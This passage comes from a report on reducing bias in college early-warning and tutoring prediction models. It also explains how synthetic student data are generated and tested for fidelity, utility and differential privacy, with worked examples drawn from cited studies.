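Leaving race out of a model does not address any of these causes. Bird and colleagues left race out, but nine of the ten most important inputs in their course model still differed on average between Black and white students.

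### When a false alarm helps and when it harms

If a flag leads to an offer of tutoring, a false alarm does a student little harm, but the help can go to the wrong people. A college that used the random forest from the national survey this way would offer tutoring to 19% of the Black students who were going to graduate anyway, and to only 35% of the white students who were not going to graduate. Gándara and Anahideh call this inefficient because money goes to students who don't need it while others at real risk go without.

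The same false alarm can keep a capable student from being admitted or, in course advice, push a student towards an easier subject. Every Learner Everywhere describes an investigation by The Markup, a news site, into Navigate, advising software that many large public universities use. The software flagged Black students as at high risk of not graduating in their chosen subject four times as often as white students. That figure doesn't show how many of the flags were false alarms. But an adviser who responds to a flag by suggesting another subject could end the plans of a student who would have succeeded, and no later record would reveal the mistake.

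In a tutoring program, a false alarm means the model predicts a wrong answer from a student who can give the right one. The student then gets more practice on a skill they already have, which wastes time and may discourage them. The opposite error can be worse, because the program moves the student on to work that depends on a skill they haven't learned.

A false alarm in course placement can send a student to a remedial class when they could have passed the college-level one. Colleges made such mistakes before they used algorithms. In the seven-college experiment, placement by test scores alone discriminated substantially more than placement by algorithm, so a college that went back to the test because the algorithm's errors were uneven would have made the unevenness worse. The algorithm also increased the number of college credits students earned.

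## Reducing bias in a prediction model

A college that finds that its model's error rates differ between student groups can change the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. Earlier changes address more of the causes, but a college that buys its system can usually change only the outputs.

### Before training: better data and reweighting

Better data help most when a model has less information about one group than another. In Virginia, for example, high school transcripts might improve predictions for first-term students more than any statistical adjustment.

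Reweighting keeps the existing records but changes how much each one counts. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, describe the usual method, which removes the link between group and outcome in the training data. Suppose 160 of 800 past students in group A failed (20%) and 80 of 200 in group B failed (40%), which is 24% overall. For each combination of group and outcome, the analyst calculates how many students there would be if both groups had failed at 24%, then divides that by the actual number to get the weight.

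| | Actual students | Students at a 24% failure rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, failed | 160 | 192 | 1.2 |
| A, succeeded | 640 | 608 | 0.95 |
| B, failed | 80 | 48 | 0.6 |
| B, succeeded | 120 | 152 | 1.27 |

During training, a failure in group B now counts half as much as a failure in group A. This may bring the data closer to the truth if biased marking had inflated group B's failures, but if those students did struggle, the model will tend to understate their risk. Reweighting often has little effect, and it barely changed the gaps in the American national survey or in the knowledge tracing audit.

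The disparate impact remover changes the inputs instead. It gives the same value to students who rank equally within their own groups. If the median student makes 900 clicks in one group and 1,100 in the other, the method might record 1,000 for both. Clicks then no longer reveal a student's group, but they still show who is more active within it.

### During training: a fairness penalty

Training normally minimises a model's prediction error. A fairness penalty adds λ × gap² to that error, where the gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions and λ sets how much the gap matters. If the average predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.60 in one group and 0.52 in the other, the gap is 0.08 and its square is 0.0064. With λ at 10 the penalty is 0.064, and with λ at 1,000 it is 6.4, so training will shrink the gap even if the error becomes much larger.

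In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) tested this penalty on a neural network that predicts students' next answers on the Eedi mathematics platform. They tried λ values of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and kept the smallest that left at most 10% of the gap in a separate set of classes. In new classes, 3% of the predicted gap remained, but the AUC fell from 0.719 to about 0.62.

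Adversarial training, which the knowledge tracing audit used, also acts at this stage, as does the most effective remedy that Gándara and colleagues tried.

### After training: different cut-offs for different groups

Suppose a college can support 190 students and flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. The system flags 92 of the 140 students in group A who will fail, but 32 of the 100 in group B who will fail. To equalise recall, the college raises the cut-off to 60% for group A and lowers it to 40% for group B.

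| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 50% → 60% | 50% → 40% |
| Students flagged | 140 → 100 | 50 → 90 |
| Failing students flagged | 92 → 70 | 32 → 50 |
| Recall | 66% → 50% | 32% → 50% |
| Precision | 66% → 70% | 64% → 56% |

Moving 40 flags from group A to group B makes recall equal for the two groups, but the college now reaches 120 failing students instead of 124. Of the 40 students who lose their flag, 22 will fail, compared with 18 of the 40 who gain one. A student in group A with a 55% risk of failing gets no help, while a student in group B with a 45% risk does.

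If the college could pay for 40 more places, it could lower the cut-off for group B without changing group A's. Recall in group B would still rise to 50%, and nobody would lose help.

### Should a model use protected attributes?

Deleting race, sex and other protected attributes from the inputs may not remove bias. One reason is that other inputs can be proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute. If most students from one postcode belong to the same ethnic group, a model that doesn't use ethnicity can still assign that group a higher risk based on postcode.

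Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested the effect of removing protected attributes from prediction models at one of the largest public universities in the United States. They used first-term records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in online degrees to predict which students would not return the following autumn. They trained models with and without four attributes: gender, underrepresented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need.

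Deleting the attributes made almost no difference. On the newest cohort, recall for online students was 67.3% with the attributes and 67.1% without them, and for campus students it was 54.1% either way. The gaps between groups did not change detectably. For campus students, both versions of the model had gaps on all four attributes, especially in recall.

Proxies only partly explain why deleting the four attributes made little difference. The other inputs could be used to predict gender to some extent, but not the other three attributes to any great degree. The four attributes together also predicted dropout very poorly, so deleting them removed little useful information from the models. Deletion could have a larger effect at a university where dropout differs more between groups.

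In the online test group of 6,939 students, including the attributes moved students with high financial need down the risk list by an average of 60 places and moved other students up by 105. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness because it narrows the difference in risk scores between the groups. But 46% of the high-need students dropped out, compared with 41% of the others. If staff use the list to decide who gets help, including the attributes would move help away from the group that needs it more.

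Later results are mixed: in Virginia, adding race helped one model but not the other.

One argument for including protected attributes is that the same record can mean different things for different groups, and a model can learn this only if its data includes the group. Yu and colleagues add that deliberately leaving race out can amount to a "colorblind" approach that preserves existing inequality. But they also describe the worry that a model will label students as at risk from their first day because of how earlier members of their group did, when students who reached college despite greater obstacles may be more likely to succeed.

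*Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) raises the further objections that predictions based on demographic details are harder to act on, since an adviser can't change a student's background, and that the categories describe many people poorly. The paper concludes that demographic data improve fairness more when used to check a model than when used as inputs. Monash University's *Colour blind learning analytics improve the success of marginalised groups* describes the opposing view, that careful design can prevent harmful labelling while the model keeps all the relevant information.

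The law depends on the country and the decision. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights frameworks allow the use of demographic data to promote equity, and the main legal concern is discriminatory outcomes. Hounzinhin and colleagues note that European Union law specially protects disability data, and that the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The duties for these high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Elsewhere, some laws restrict the use of protected attributes in decisions about individuals, while others require extra support for disadvantaged students.

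A college that deletes these attributes from the model should still keep them for audits. Deleting them often barely changes accuracy, so it makes sense to train the model with and without them and see which version has smaller gaps between student groups.

### Four remedies on the same data

Opoku and colleagues compared reweighting, deletion of the protected attribute, the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts the model's outputs. They predicted whether 25,690 Open University students would pass, and looked at gaps by gender, age, disability and the deprivation of a student's home area. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of passing students and the share of failing students that the model classified correctly.

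For gender, balanced accuracy stayed around 0.78 with every remedy. The disparate impact remover narrowed the gaps by gender, age and disability the most, while deleting the attribute worked best for deprivation. The output adjustment did worst. For age and deprivation, it lowered accuracy and left larger gaps than the other methods.

These results favour reducing bias before training, but they have two weaknesses. The inputs include each student's total clicks and number of completed assessments, apparently for the whole course, so the results don't show how the remedies would work in an early warning system. The researchers also wanted the model to identify at-risk students equally well in every group, but their main fairness measure, as they define it, compares the share of passing students in each group whom the model correctly predicted would pass. It therefore tests for equal false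 alarm rates rather than equal recall of at-risk students.

### Six adjustments to a model that a college can't change

McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to study the case where a college can adjust only the outputs of a vendor's model. They could not experiment on the vendor's software, so they built a substitute that predicted at enrolment which students would complete their programme. None of the adjustments used the model's internals or retrained it. After calibration, the model's AUC was 0.863 on 42,138 test records.

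The paper counts "predicted successful" as positive, so a false positive is a missed student (one predicted to succeed who did not complete) and a false negative is a false alarm. Before any adjustment, the calibrated model missed 56% of the women who did not complete, compared with 41% of the men. By age, it missed 67% of non-completing students over 35, compared with 43% of those under 25. The table shows how each adjustment affected the results for domestic and international students.

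| Adjustment | What it does | Flagged (domestic / international) | Unsuccessful students missed (domestic / international) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| GetFair | Finds one new cut-off for everyone by weighing fairness against accuracy | 21% / 8% | 50% / 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalculates the scores separately for each group | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| Reject option | Near the cut-off, clears a "deprived" group and flags everyone else | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% |
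| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that a formula marks as biased | 24% / 9% | 44% / 55% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces some predictions with a second model's prediction for a similar student in another group | 24% / 4% | 44% / 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Gives each group its own cut-off, so that about half of each is flagged | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% |

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. Both methods treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students.

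McConvey and colleagues say this favours a group that was already advantaged, because they treat a prediction of success as the favourable result. But in an early warning system, students predicted to succeed also get less help. The share of unsuccessful international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject option now cut the difference in predicted success from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but it missed 50% of the unsuccessful domestic students instead of 44%. The bias mitigation method changed nothing. The researchers chose to use group size in their own versions of these methods, so other versions may not make this mistake. A college should find out which group a method treats as disadvantaged before using it.

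McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the fairness figures on a dashboard while prediction errors for students stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is using bias scores to reduce the gender gap.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 3.4% → 0.2% | 6.9% → 0.5% |
| Unsuccessful students missed | 56% → 84% | 41% → 73% |

The gap in false alarm rates almost disappeared because the method removed more than 4,800 flags, many of them for students who needed help.

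Group-balanced conformal prediction has the opposite problem of flagging too many students, about half of the total. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

No method clearly helped the 154 students of unknown gender. This category combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing data, and only 42 were in the test set. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded and that the calibrated model wrongly flagged six of those 18, a much higher false alarm rate than for women or men. Reject option removed four flags in this group, one from a student who succeeded and three from students who did not. With so few students, a college can't tell whether an adjustment works, so it should review their cases individually.

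The researchers could not check whether their substitute makes the same predictions as the vendor's model, and the data come from one college and do not include race or disability. The exact rates therefore may not apply elsewhere. But the problem with group size can arise wherever the smaller group isn't the one at a disadvantage.

### When equal predictions hide a real need

Some remedies are meant to make the average prediction the same for every group. If the groups differ in what they know, a model that does this is wrong about at least one of them.

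Suppose 70% of students in group A and 50% in group B can answer the next question in a tutoring program. Group A has 60 students and group B has 40, so the overall figure is 62%. A model that predicts 62% for everyone has no gap between the groups' predictions, but it overestimates group B by 12 points. If the program offers a hint whenever the predicted chance is below 60%, group B will get no hints. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that the program could also give these students exercises that are too hard, or end their practice on a skill too early.

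On Eedi, students eligible for financial support answered correctly about 8 percentage points less often than others. The network was not given data on eligibility, but it still predicted a gap of about 5 points. The researchers tried to erase the network's internal information about eligibility, but 61% of the predicted gap remained, partly because the two groups were working on different skills. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the predicted gap, but lowered the AUC by 0.077 and raised the Brier score by 0.021.

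The paper also gives a formula for the minimum loss of accuracy from removing the gap. For the best possible model, the Brier score increases by at least *V* × *r*². *V* is the variance of the model's predictions (the average squared distance from their mean), and *r* is the correlation between a student's predicted success and the probability, given the same inputs, that the student belongs to a particular group. If *V* is 0.04 and *r* is 0.7, the minimum increase is 0.04 × 0.49, or about 0.02. If *r* is 0.1 instead, the minimum increase is 0.0004.

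Removing a gap between groups lowers accuracy only slightly when the inputs that reveal a student's group are weak predictors of success, but much more when the same inputs predict both. In Open University data, the predicted gaps by gender and by disability were of similar size, but the correlation was 0.27 for gender and 0.77 for disability. Removing the disability gap lowered accuracy about eight times as much as removing the gender gap.

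A gap between groups in the records doesn't always reflect a difference in how much help students need. If teachers mark one group too harshly, more equal predictions could be closer to the truth. The formula can't distinguish a real difference in need from a gap caused by harsh marking, because it measures error against the recorded outcomes.

When the need for help is real, Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping the accurate predictions and applying fairness to the decision about who gets help. They tested this with a tutor and simulated students. One version of the tutor was designed to narrow the gap in knowledge between groups without letting either group's average fall. It did so by raising the weaker group's average, and used 9% to 14% more help. A version without that protection narrowed the gap just as much, but partly by lowering the stronger group's average. Giving extra help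 to the weaker group worked as well as the protected version or better. Because the students were simulated, the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Deciding what to do

A college that has found a gap can work through these steps:

1. **Check that chance doesn't explain the gap.** If the group is too small to tell, collect more data before changing the model.
2. **Check the label.** If biased marking causes the gap, or if the label counts transfers as failures, change the target. Adjusting the outputs won't solve this, because the college would judge the adjustment against the same faulty label.
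3. **Check the inputs.** If the model ranks one group's students less accurately because their records are short or incomplete, collect better data before trying a statistical remedy.
4. **Respond to real differences in need with help.** Keep predictions that describe the difference correctly, and add places for the group that needs them. McConvey and colleagues cite research showing that expanding support can do more good than improving the choice of who receives it.
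5. **Test the remedies that the college can use.** If it controls the training, it can compare versions with and without protected attributes, with reweighting and with a fairness penalty. If a vendor controls the model, it can test new cut-offs. Either way, it should use a later cohort and take legal advice before treating individuals differently by group.
6. **Count who gains and who loses a flag.** Do this for every group, and count how many of those students went on to fail. Reject a remedy that closes the gap mainly by missing more students, or that flags more students than advisers can see.
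7. **Use the contract.** McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts with vendors require information about the training data, regular audits, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained.
8. **Abandon the model if it still fails.** A college should stop using it if it finds no more failing students than a simple rule would, if its flags don't lead to useful help, or if the vendor won't allow the checks above. The college can instead offer support to every new student and let teachers refer students or students ask for help themselves.

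## Generating synthetic student data and testing it

Measuring and reducing bias takes detailed records of many students. Privacy rules often stop colleges from sharing such records, and some groups are too small to study. Synthetic data, which are artificial student records generated to resemble real ones, can ease both problems. They are openly artificial, unlike the fake enrolments that fraudsters create. How reliable they are depends on what they are used for.

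### Three purposes and their tests

*The Role of Synthetic Data in Educational Research*, a review of 29 articles, sorts the uses of synthetic data into seven areas. Testing the data only requires distinguishing three purposes.

| Purpose | What the data must get right | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing records without exposing students | The patterns that researchers will study | Repeat the analysis on real records, and limit what the release reveals about any one student |
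| Enlarging a rare group in training data | The features that help to predict that group's results | Train with and without the added records, then test on real members of the group |
| Simulating learners to test software | How students respond to the software | Compare the simulated responses with those of real students |

Data that pass one of these tests can fail another. Random valid values are enough to check that a program runs, but a researcher can't learn from them why students leave. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (Faul, Spycher and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical records, likewise argues that the tests should fit the intended use.

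### How the generators work

The simplest methods resample real records. Random oversampling copies students from a rare group until the group is large enough. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates new records instead. It picks a student in the rare group, finds the most similar students in that group (usually five), chooses one of them, and places a new record at a random point between the two. Suppose one student has 10 logins and a mark of 50, and a neighbour has 20 logins and a mark of 60. A point 30% of the way from the first student to the second has 13 logins and a mark of 53.

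A Gaussian copula separates the shape of each column from the relationships between columns. It works in five steps:

1. Replace each value with its rank as a share of all students. A mark higher than 84% of the others becomes 0.84.
2. Convert this share to a position on a bell curve. For 0.84, that is about one standard deviation above the mean.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of converted columns.
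4. Draw random positions that have the same correlations.
5. Convert each position back. If the new student is one standard deviation above the mean, the student receives the mark at the 84th percentile of the real data.

The copula method keeps the shape of each column but reduces each relationship between columns to one number. If extra tutoring helps only students below a certain mark, for example, the synthetic data may instead show a weak trend across all students. Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* that their own copula may lose some complex relationships like this.

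Neural generators can learn more complicated patterns. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them, so changing those numbers slightly produces a new record. A variational autoencoder learns a range of compressed values for each record rather than a single point, which makes it easier to generate new student records from random draws. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. These networks usually need a lot of data, and they can memorise unusual students' records.

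A newer method uses language models to generate synthetic data without training them on student records. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, tested it on the mathematics study habits of 120 Japanese seventh-graders a year over three years. The data included each student's weekly minutes of study in four parts of the day for 17 weeks, or 68 numbers per student, and a low, average or high exam result.

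The researchers calculated how often students had no recorded study in each part of the day and added random noise to these figures. They gave three language models the noisy figures and a description of the data, but no real records, and each model wrote a Python program to generate synthetic students. They then pooled the programs' output and drew 120 students from it. By a standard measure of similarity, the results were about as close to the real data as those of a neural generator, which took much more work to build.

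### Differential privacy and its budget

The noise in that method provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person. Take two sets of records that differ in only one student. A method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*:

P(result in *S* from one set of records) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result in *S* from the other) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 (*e*) times as likely with a student's record as without it. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that a student was in the data could then become at most 73% sure. With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. With an ε of 10, it is above 99.99%, which is almost no protection.

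Suppose 12 students on a course have declared a disability, and the college wants to publish the number with an ε of 1. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at 0 and has a scale of 1/ε. If the noise is +1.4, the college publishes 13.4. Without one of those students, the true count would be 11, and publishing 13.4 would require noise of +2.4. Noise of +1.4 is *e* times as likely as noise of +2.4, which is the largest ratio that an ε of 1 allows, so a reader can infer little from the published figure about whether that student is in the data.

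At this setting, the noise is within 3 students 95% of the time. Stronger privacy adds more noise, which affects small groups the most. With an ε of 0.1, the noise is within 30 students 95% of the time, which makes a count of 12 useless but hardly affects a count of 5,000.

Every further release about the same students uses more of the privacy budget. The ε values add up, so ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each use a total of 1. This makes it hard to publish useful tables with many columns. To publish counts for 36 columns within a total budget of 0.5, a college would have to add noise with a scale of 72 to every count, which is too much for the counts to be useful in a year group of 120.

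A college should therefore check how a tool divides the privacy budget. Diaz Ramos and colleagues give half of their default budget of 1 to the columns and half to the correlations. But their published formulas add only enough noise to each column's counts to keep a single column within that half. Every student has a value in every column, so by simple addition the columns of a 36-column table use a total of 18 (36 × 0.5), unless the software divides the budget further.

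### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistics of the real data. A common score averages how well the two agree on each column and each pair of columns, with 1 as a perfect match. On five public datasets, Diaz Ramos and colleagues' copula averaged 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 for four other generators.

Utility is how well synthetic data serve the intended analysis. For prediction, the usual test is to train a model on synthetic student data, test it on real data, and compare it with a model trained on real data. The data used to build the generator must exclude the test students. High fidelity doesn't guarantee high utility. In the same comparison, models trained on the copula's data lost 17% of their accuracy, while those trained on data from a variational autoencoder, which had the lowest fidelity, lost 9%.

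Privacy tests look for signs that the synthetic data reveals something about real students. One measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. Another simulates an attacker who tries to work out whether a particular student was in the original data. Diaz Ramos and colleagues also count it as good for privacy when a classifier can't tell synthetic records from real ones, but this tests realism, since an exact copy of the student database would also pass.

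Chinodakufa, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) compared six generators on a public dataset of 10,000 students in *Synthetic Data in Education*. Their utility score measures how well models trained on synthetic data perform on real data.

| Method | Utility | Average distance to the closest real record |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.997 | 0.02 |
| Copying students at random (two methods) | 0.997 | 0.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.833 | 1.00 |
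| CopulaGAN (a copula with an adversarial network) | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder | 0.533 | 0.99 |

The resampling methods score almost perfectly because they output real students or near-copies of them. Their utility score is also doubtful, because the paper describes applying SMOTE to the original dataset and training neural generators on the complete dataset. If that data included the test students, the resampled records exposed the model to the test outcomes during training.

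Chinodakufa and colleagues recommend resampling for internal work and variational autoencoders for sharing data outside the institution. The first recommendation is sensible if analysts resample only the training set. The second is riskier. The variational autoencoder scored only 0.58, compared with 0.92 for resampling, on a broader utility score that includes how well models predicted numbers as well as categories. The paper's claim that the autoencoder ensures "complete privacy protection" is also based only on the distance between synthetic and real records.

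### Why distance is not a guarantee

An average distance can hide a copied record. If 999 synthetic students are each at a distance of 1 from the closest real student and one is an exact copy, the average is still 0.999.

A synthetic record can also reveal private information about a real student without being close to any real record overall. Suppose the only 61-year-old on a nursing course owes the college money. A synthetic record of a 61-year-old nursing student who owes money could reveal this debt, even if all the marks and dates are different. The distance between the two records would be large because most columns don't match, but someone who knows the student would need only the age, course and debt columns.

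A short distance between a synthetic record and a real one may be harmless, because many first-year students have similar ages and marks, and some synthetic records will resemble real ones by chance. A better test also measures the distance to real student records that the generator was not trained on. If the synthetic records are systematically closer to the training records, the generator has probably memorised some of them.

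Even this test covers only one release and one way of attacking it. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whatever else they know, and it applies to everything the method could have produced. Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, therefore treat distance checks as evidence for a privacy review, but not as a replacement for the formal budget. The checks are still useful on differentially private data because they can expose a programming mistake or a budget too large to protect anyone.

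### How much prediction suffers

Models trained on synthetic data can lose a lot of accuracy even when no noise is added for privacy. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* compared models trained on the public Faketucky dataset with models trained on a synthetic version generated with a Gaussian copula.

| | Original data | Copula data |
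|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.710 |
| Precision | 0.786 | 0.559 |
| Recall | 0.866 | 0.432 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.824 | 0.487 |

The average of the four measures fell by 34.4%, and recall halved. About 78% of the students with a known outcome had left, so a rule that predicted departure for everyone would have been more accurate than the models trained on copula data. Adding differential privacy with an ε of 1 made the results worse, and a smaller ε made the models unusable.

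These figures may not apply to other data. Faketucky is itself synthetic, so the copula was not fitted to real student records. Zheng and colleagues used a different private generator with an ε of 1 on real records of 4,424 students. A dropout model trained on the synthetic records had an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.819 for one trained on the real records. An ε of 1 is therefore not a general limit below which synthetic data stop working, and each college has to test its own data.

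The retention researchers then stopped trying to make synthetic data realistic. To stand in for the private records of 720 students at one American university, they generated mock students with valid but random values, such as grade averages between 0 and 4. Researchers at three universities used the mock data to write prediction programs, and the university that owned the real records ran the programs on them. The three models performed almost equally well, although each found only 37% to 42% of the students who left. The models were trained only on the real records, so random data was enough for developing working code, but it can't help a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

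### ReLEAF: explore synthetic data, then check the real data

ReLEAF, a platform developed at Kyoto University, is designed for such exploration. Ito, Hsu and Ogata describe it in *ReLEAF* (2026). It combines synthetic records from the language-model method with a way to check findings:

1. A researcher downloads the synthetic records and looks for patterns.
2. The researcher submits a research question and a short program that answers it. An AI assistant can help to write and check the program.
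3. A human reviewer decides whether the results could expose a student.
4. If the reviewer approves, the data owner runs the program on the real records.
5. The researcher receives only the results, such as averages or a chart.

The rules forbid individual records, minimum and maximum values, and scatter plots in which each dot is a student. Results must be rounded and relevant to the question. In one trial with six researchers, the reviewer approved 29 of 40 requests and spent less than half an hour on most of them. By comparison, researchers waited 8 to 15 months for records from three British health data providers. One of the platform's authors did all the reviewing, so the trials don't show whether different reviewers would agree.

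Disclosures can be hard to spot. In a later trial with 90 undergraduates, one student asked for average marks grouped by how regularly pupils studied. The program left out the averages for groups of one but still printed the size of each group. On the synthetic data, it showed a single pupil in the least active group. With real data, such a table could let classmates identify that pupil. The AI assistant had approved the request, but the human reviewer rejected it.

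Checking findings on real data also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the platform adds no noise to these results. Ito and colleagues estimated the extra risk by simulating an attacker who tries to tell whether a particular student was in the data. The risk was moderate overall but much higher for one researcher's requests, which used a method sensitive to unusual students. Those requests returned fairly little output, so limiting the amount of output would not have solved the problem.

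The checks were necessary. In a pilot, four researchers submitted 25 requests and judged how well their findings from synthetic data held up on real data.

| Result on real data | Score | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the findings confirmed | 0 | 8 |
| Some confirmed | 0.5 | 16 |
| Most confirmed | 1 | 1 |

The average score is 9 / 25, or 0.36. This is an average of rough judgements, although the paper reports it as 36% of findings confirmed on average. Only one of the 25 requests had most of its findings confirmed. The averages for the three years were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.50, even though all three synthetic datasets had similar fidelity scores. With so few requests, some of the difference between years could be due to chance.

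The platform can still be working when the confirmation rate is low, since the second stage exists to catch false findings before anyone publishes them. But people have to use that stage, and the undergraduates recorded a comparison with the real results for only 124 of the 190 requests that the reviewer approved.

### Patterns that the synthetic data leave out

Checking findings from synthetic data can remove false ones, but it can't recover a real pattern that is missing from the data. Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, found such a pattern in four year groups from ReLEAF, each with 117 to 120 students.

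For each week of the term, the researchers linked students who had studied for similar amounts of time at similar times of day, then counted the separate clusters. If Aiko is linked to Ben and Ben to Chie, while Daiki has no links, there are two clusters. A large change in the number of clusters from week to week means that the class is reorganising its study habits. The researchers measured this change with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

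| Year | Real | Synthetic | Real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.539 | 0.149 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 0.399 | 0.152 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 0.423 | 0.086 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 0.431 | 0.126 | 3.4 |

The real classes varied 2.6 to 4.9 times as much across the term as their synthetic versions. Yet the synthetic classes' average number of clusters was close to the real figure in two of the four years, so comparing only averages would not have revealed the difference in those years.

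The noisy summaries given to the language models seem to be the cause. One summary described how evenly study was spread over the weeks, but not which weeks were busy. The models apparently generated plausible busy weeks based on the exam timetable. In every year, the synthetic students studied unusually hard in the week of the mid-term exam, but for the real students that week was only the ninth to fifteenth busiest of 18. Users in the first ReLEAF trial had similarly noticed that the synthetic data tended to confirm what they expected.

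A researcher who explored only these synthetic records would see a class that hardly changed and have no reason to ask why real classes change. Inoue and Yasutake suggest that such gaps may help explain the low confirmation rate, but they did not test this.

Better synthetic data can pass the test. A Gaussian copula built from weekly records of four Open University courses kept the correlations across each student's whole course, and the variation in its data was within 3.5% of the real figure for all four. But the copula used the exact correlations, and it is an open question whether a college could release such detailed information with differential privacy and still have useful data. The Japanese results also come from one subject at one school, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

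### Can synthetic data guide support decisions?

A college might use shared data to decide whether to spend money on scholarships or on help with fees. Zheng and colleagues tested whether synthetic data would support the same decision. They used the records of 4,424 students to estimate how much the dropout rate differed by whether students had a scholarship, were up to date with their fees, or had debts, adjusting for background details known at enrolment. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

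| | Scholarship | Fees up to date | In debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | −19 | −57 | +34 |
| Gaussian copula | −6 | −13 | +8 |
| Private generator, ε = 1 | −27 | −68 | +54 |
| Private generator, ε = 5 | −32 | −71 | +39 |
| Private generator, ε = 10 | −9 | −48 | +35 |

Every generator kept the direction and order of all three relationships, but their sizes were much less reliable. The copula shrank the differences by 67% to 78%, so a college could conclude that debt hardly matters. The private generator changed them by between −54% and +66%. A larger privacy budget (ε) didn't always help, since the scholarship figure had its largest relative error at ε = 5. Each version came from a single random seed, so some differences between budgets may be due to chance.

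Synthetic data may therefore be good enough to suggest which factors to study, but the college should make the final estimate from real records. Even the real figures don't prove that paying a student's fees would keep them enrolled. Some students may stop paying because they have already decided to leave.

### Small groups

Generators can keep a small group visible in data that a college could not otherwise share, but they can also distort the group or remove it. Diaz Ramos and colleagues found that when a generator smooths the data, it harms the data on rare groups first. They applied their own copula to 7,506 records from an online learning platform, where requests for a hint made up less than 0.2% of actions. It generated 16 hint requests among 10,332 synthetic actions, close to the real share. This shows that the copula preserved how common hint requests were, but not whether it preserved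 the characteristics of the students who made them.

Privacy noise can erase a very small group. This method assigns half of the default privacy budget to the columns, so the noise in a count has a scale of 2. Any count that falls below 0 becomes 0. A category with one student therefore has a 30% chance of disappearing, and a category with three students has an 11% chance.

The damage can build up if people generate new synthetic data from old synthetic data. In a ten-round test on a standard benchmark dataset, the fidelity score of one neural generator fell from 89% to 49%, while the copula's fell only from 96% to 95%. Rare groups are especially at risk, because a group missing from one round can't return in the next. Generating each new dataset from the real records is safer.

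Enlarging a small group with SMOTE adds records but no new information. If a college has records of only five students from a group, every synthetic record lies between two of those five. If none of the five failed, the method can't show what a failing student in that group looks like. More balanced training data can still help a model that would otherwise ignore the group, but the earlier audit of online dropout models showed that this benefit isn't guaranteed.

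Synthetic students must not count towards the size of a group in a bias audit. In the earlier example of a group with 20 succeeding students, the false alarm rate had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Copying each student 100 times would appear to shrink that margin to less than 2 points, although the college would have learned nothing more about the group.

### Simulated learners

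A simulated learner is a program that responds to a lesson or a tutor as a student might. Developers use simulated learners to find faults before real students use the software, as in the earlier test of a fairer tutor, and teachers can practise on them. Hershkovitz and Alexandron note that simulated learners have become common in research on student logs because large datasets are hard to obtain. The conclusions of such research depend on whether the simulated learners behave like real students.

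*Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four goals for simulated learners: developing a theory of learning, comparing ways of teaching, building tutoring programs automatically, and giving real students a simulated student to teach. It proposes separate tests for each goal. A simulated learner that makes a good pupil for a child to teach might be a poor guide to which of two lessons works better.

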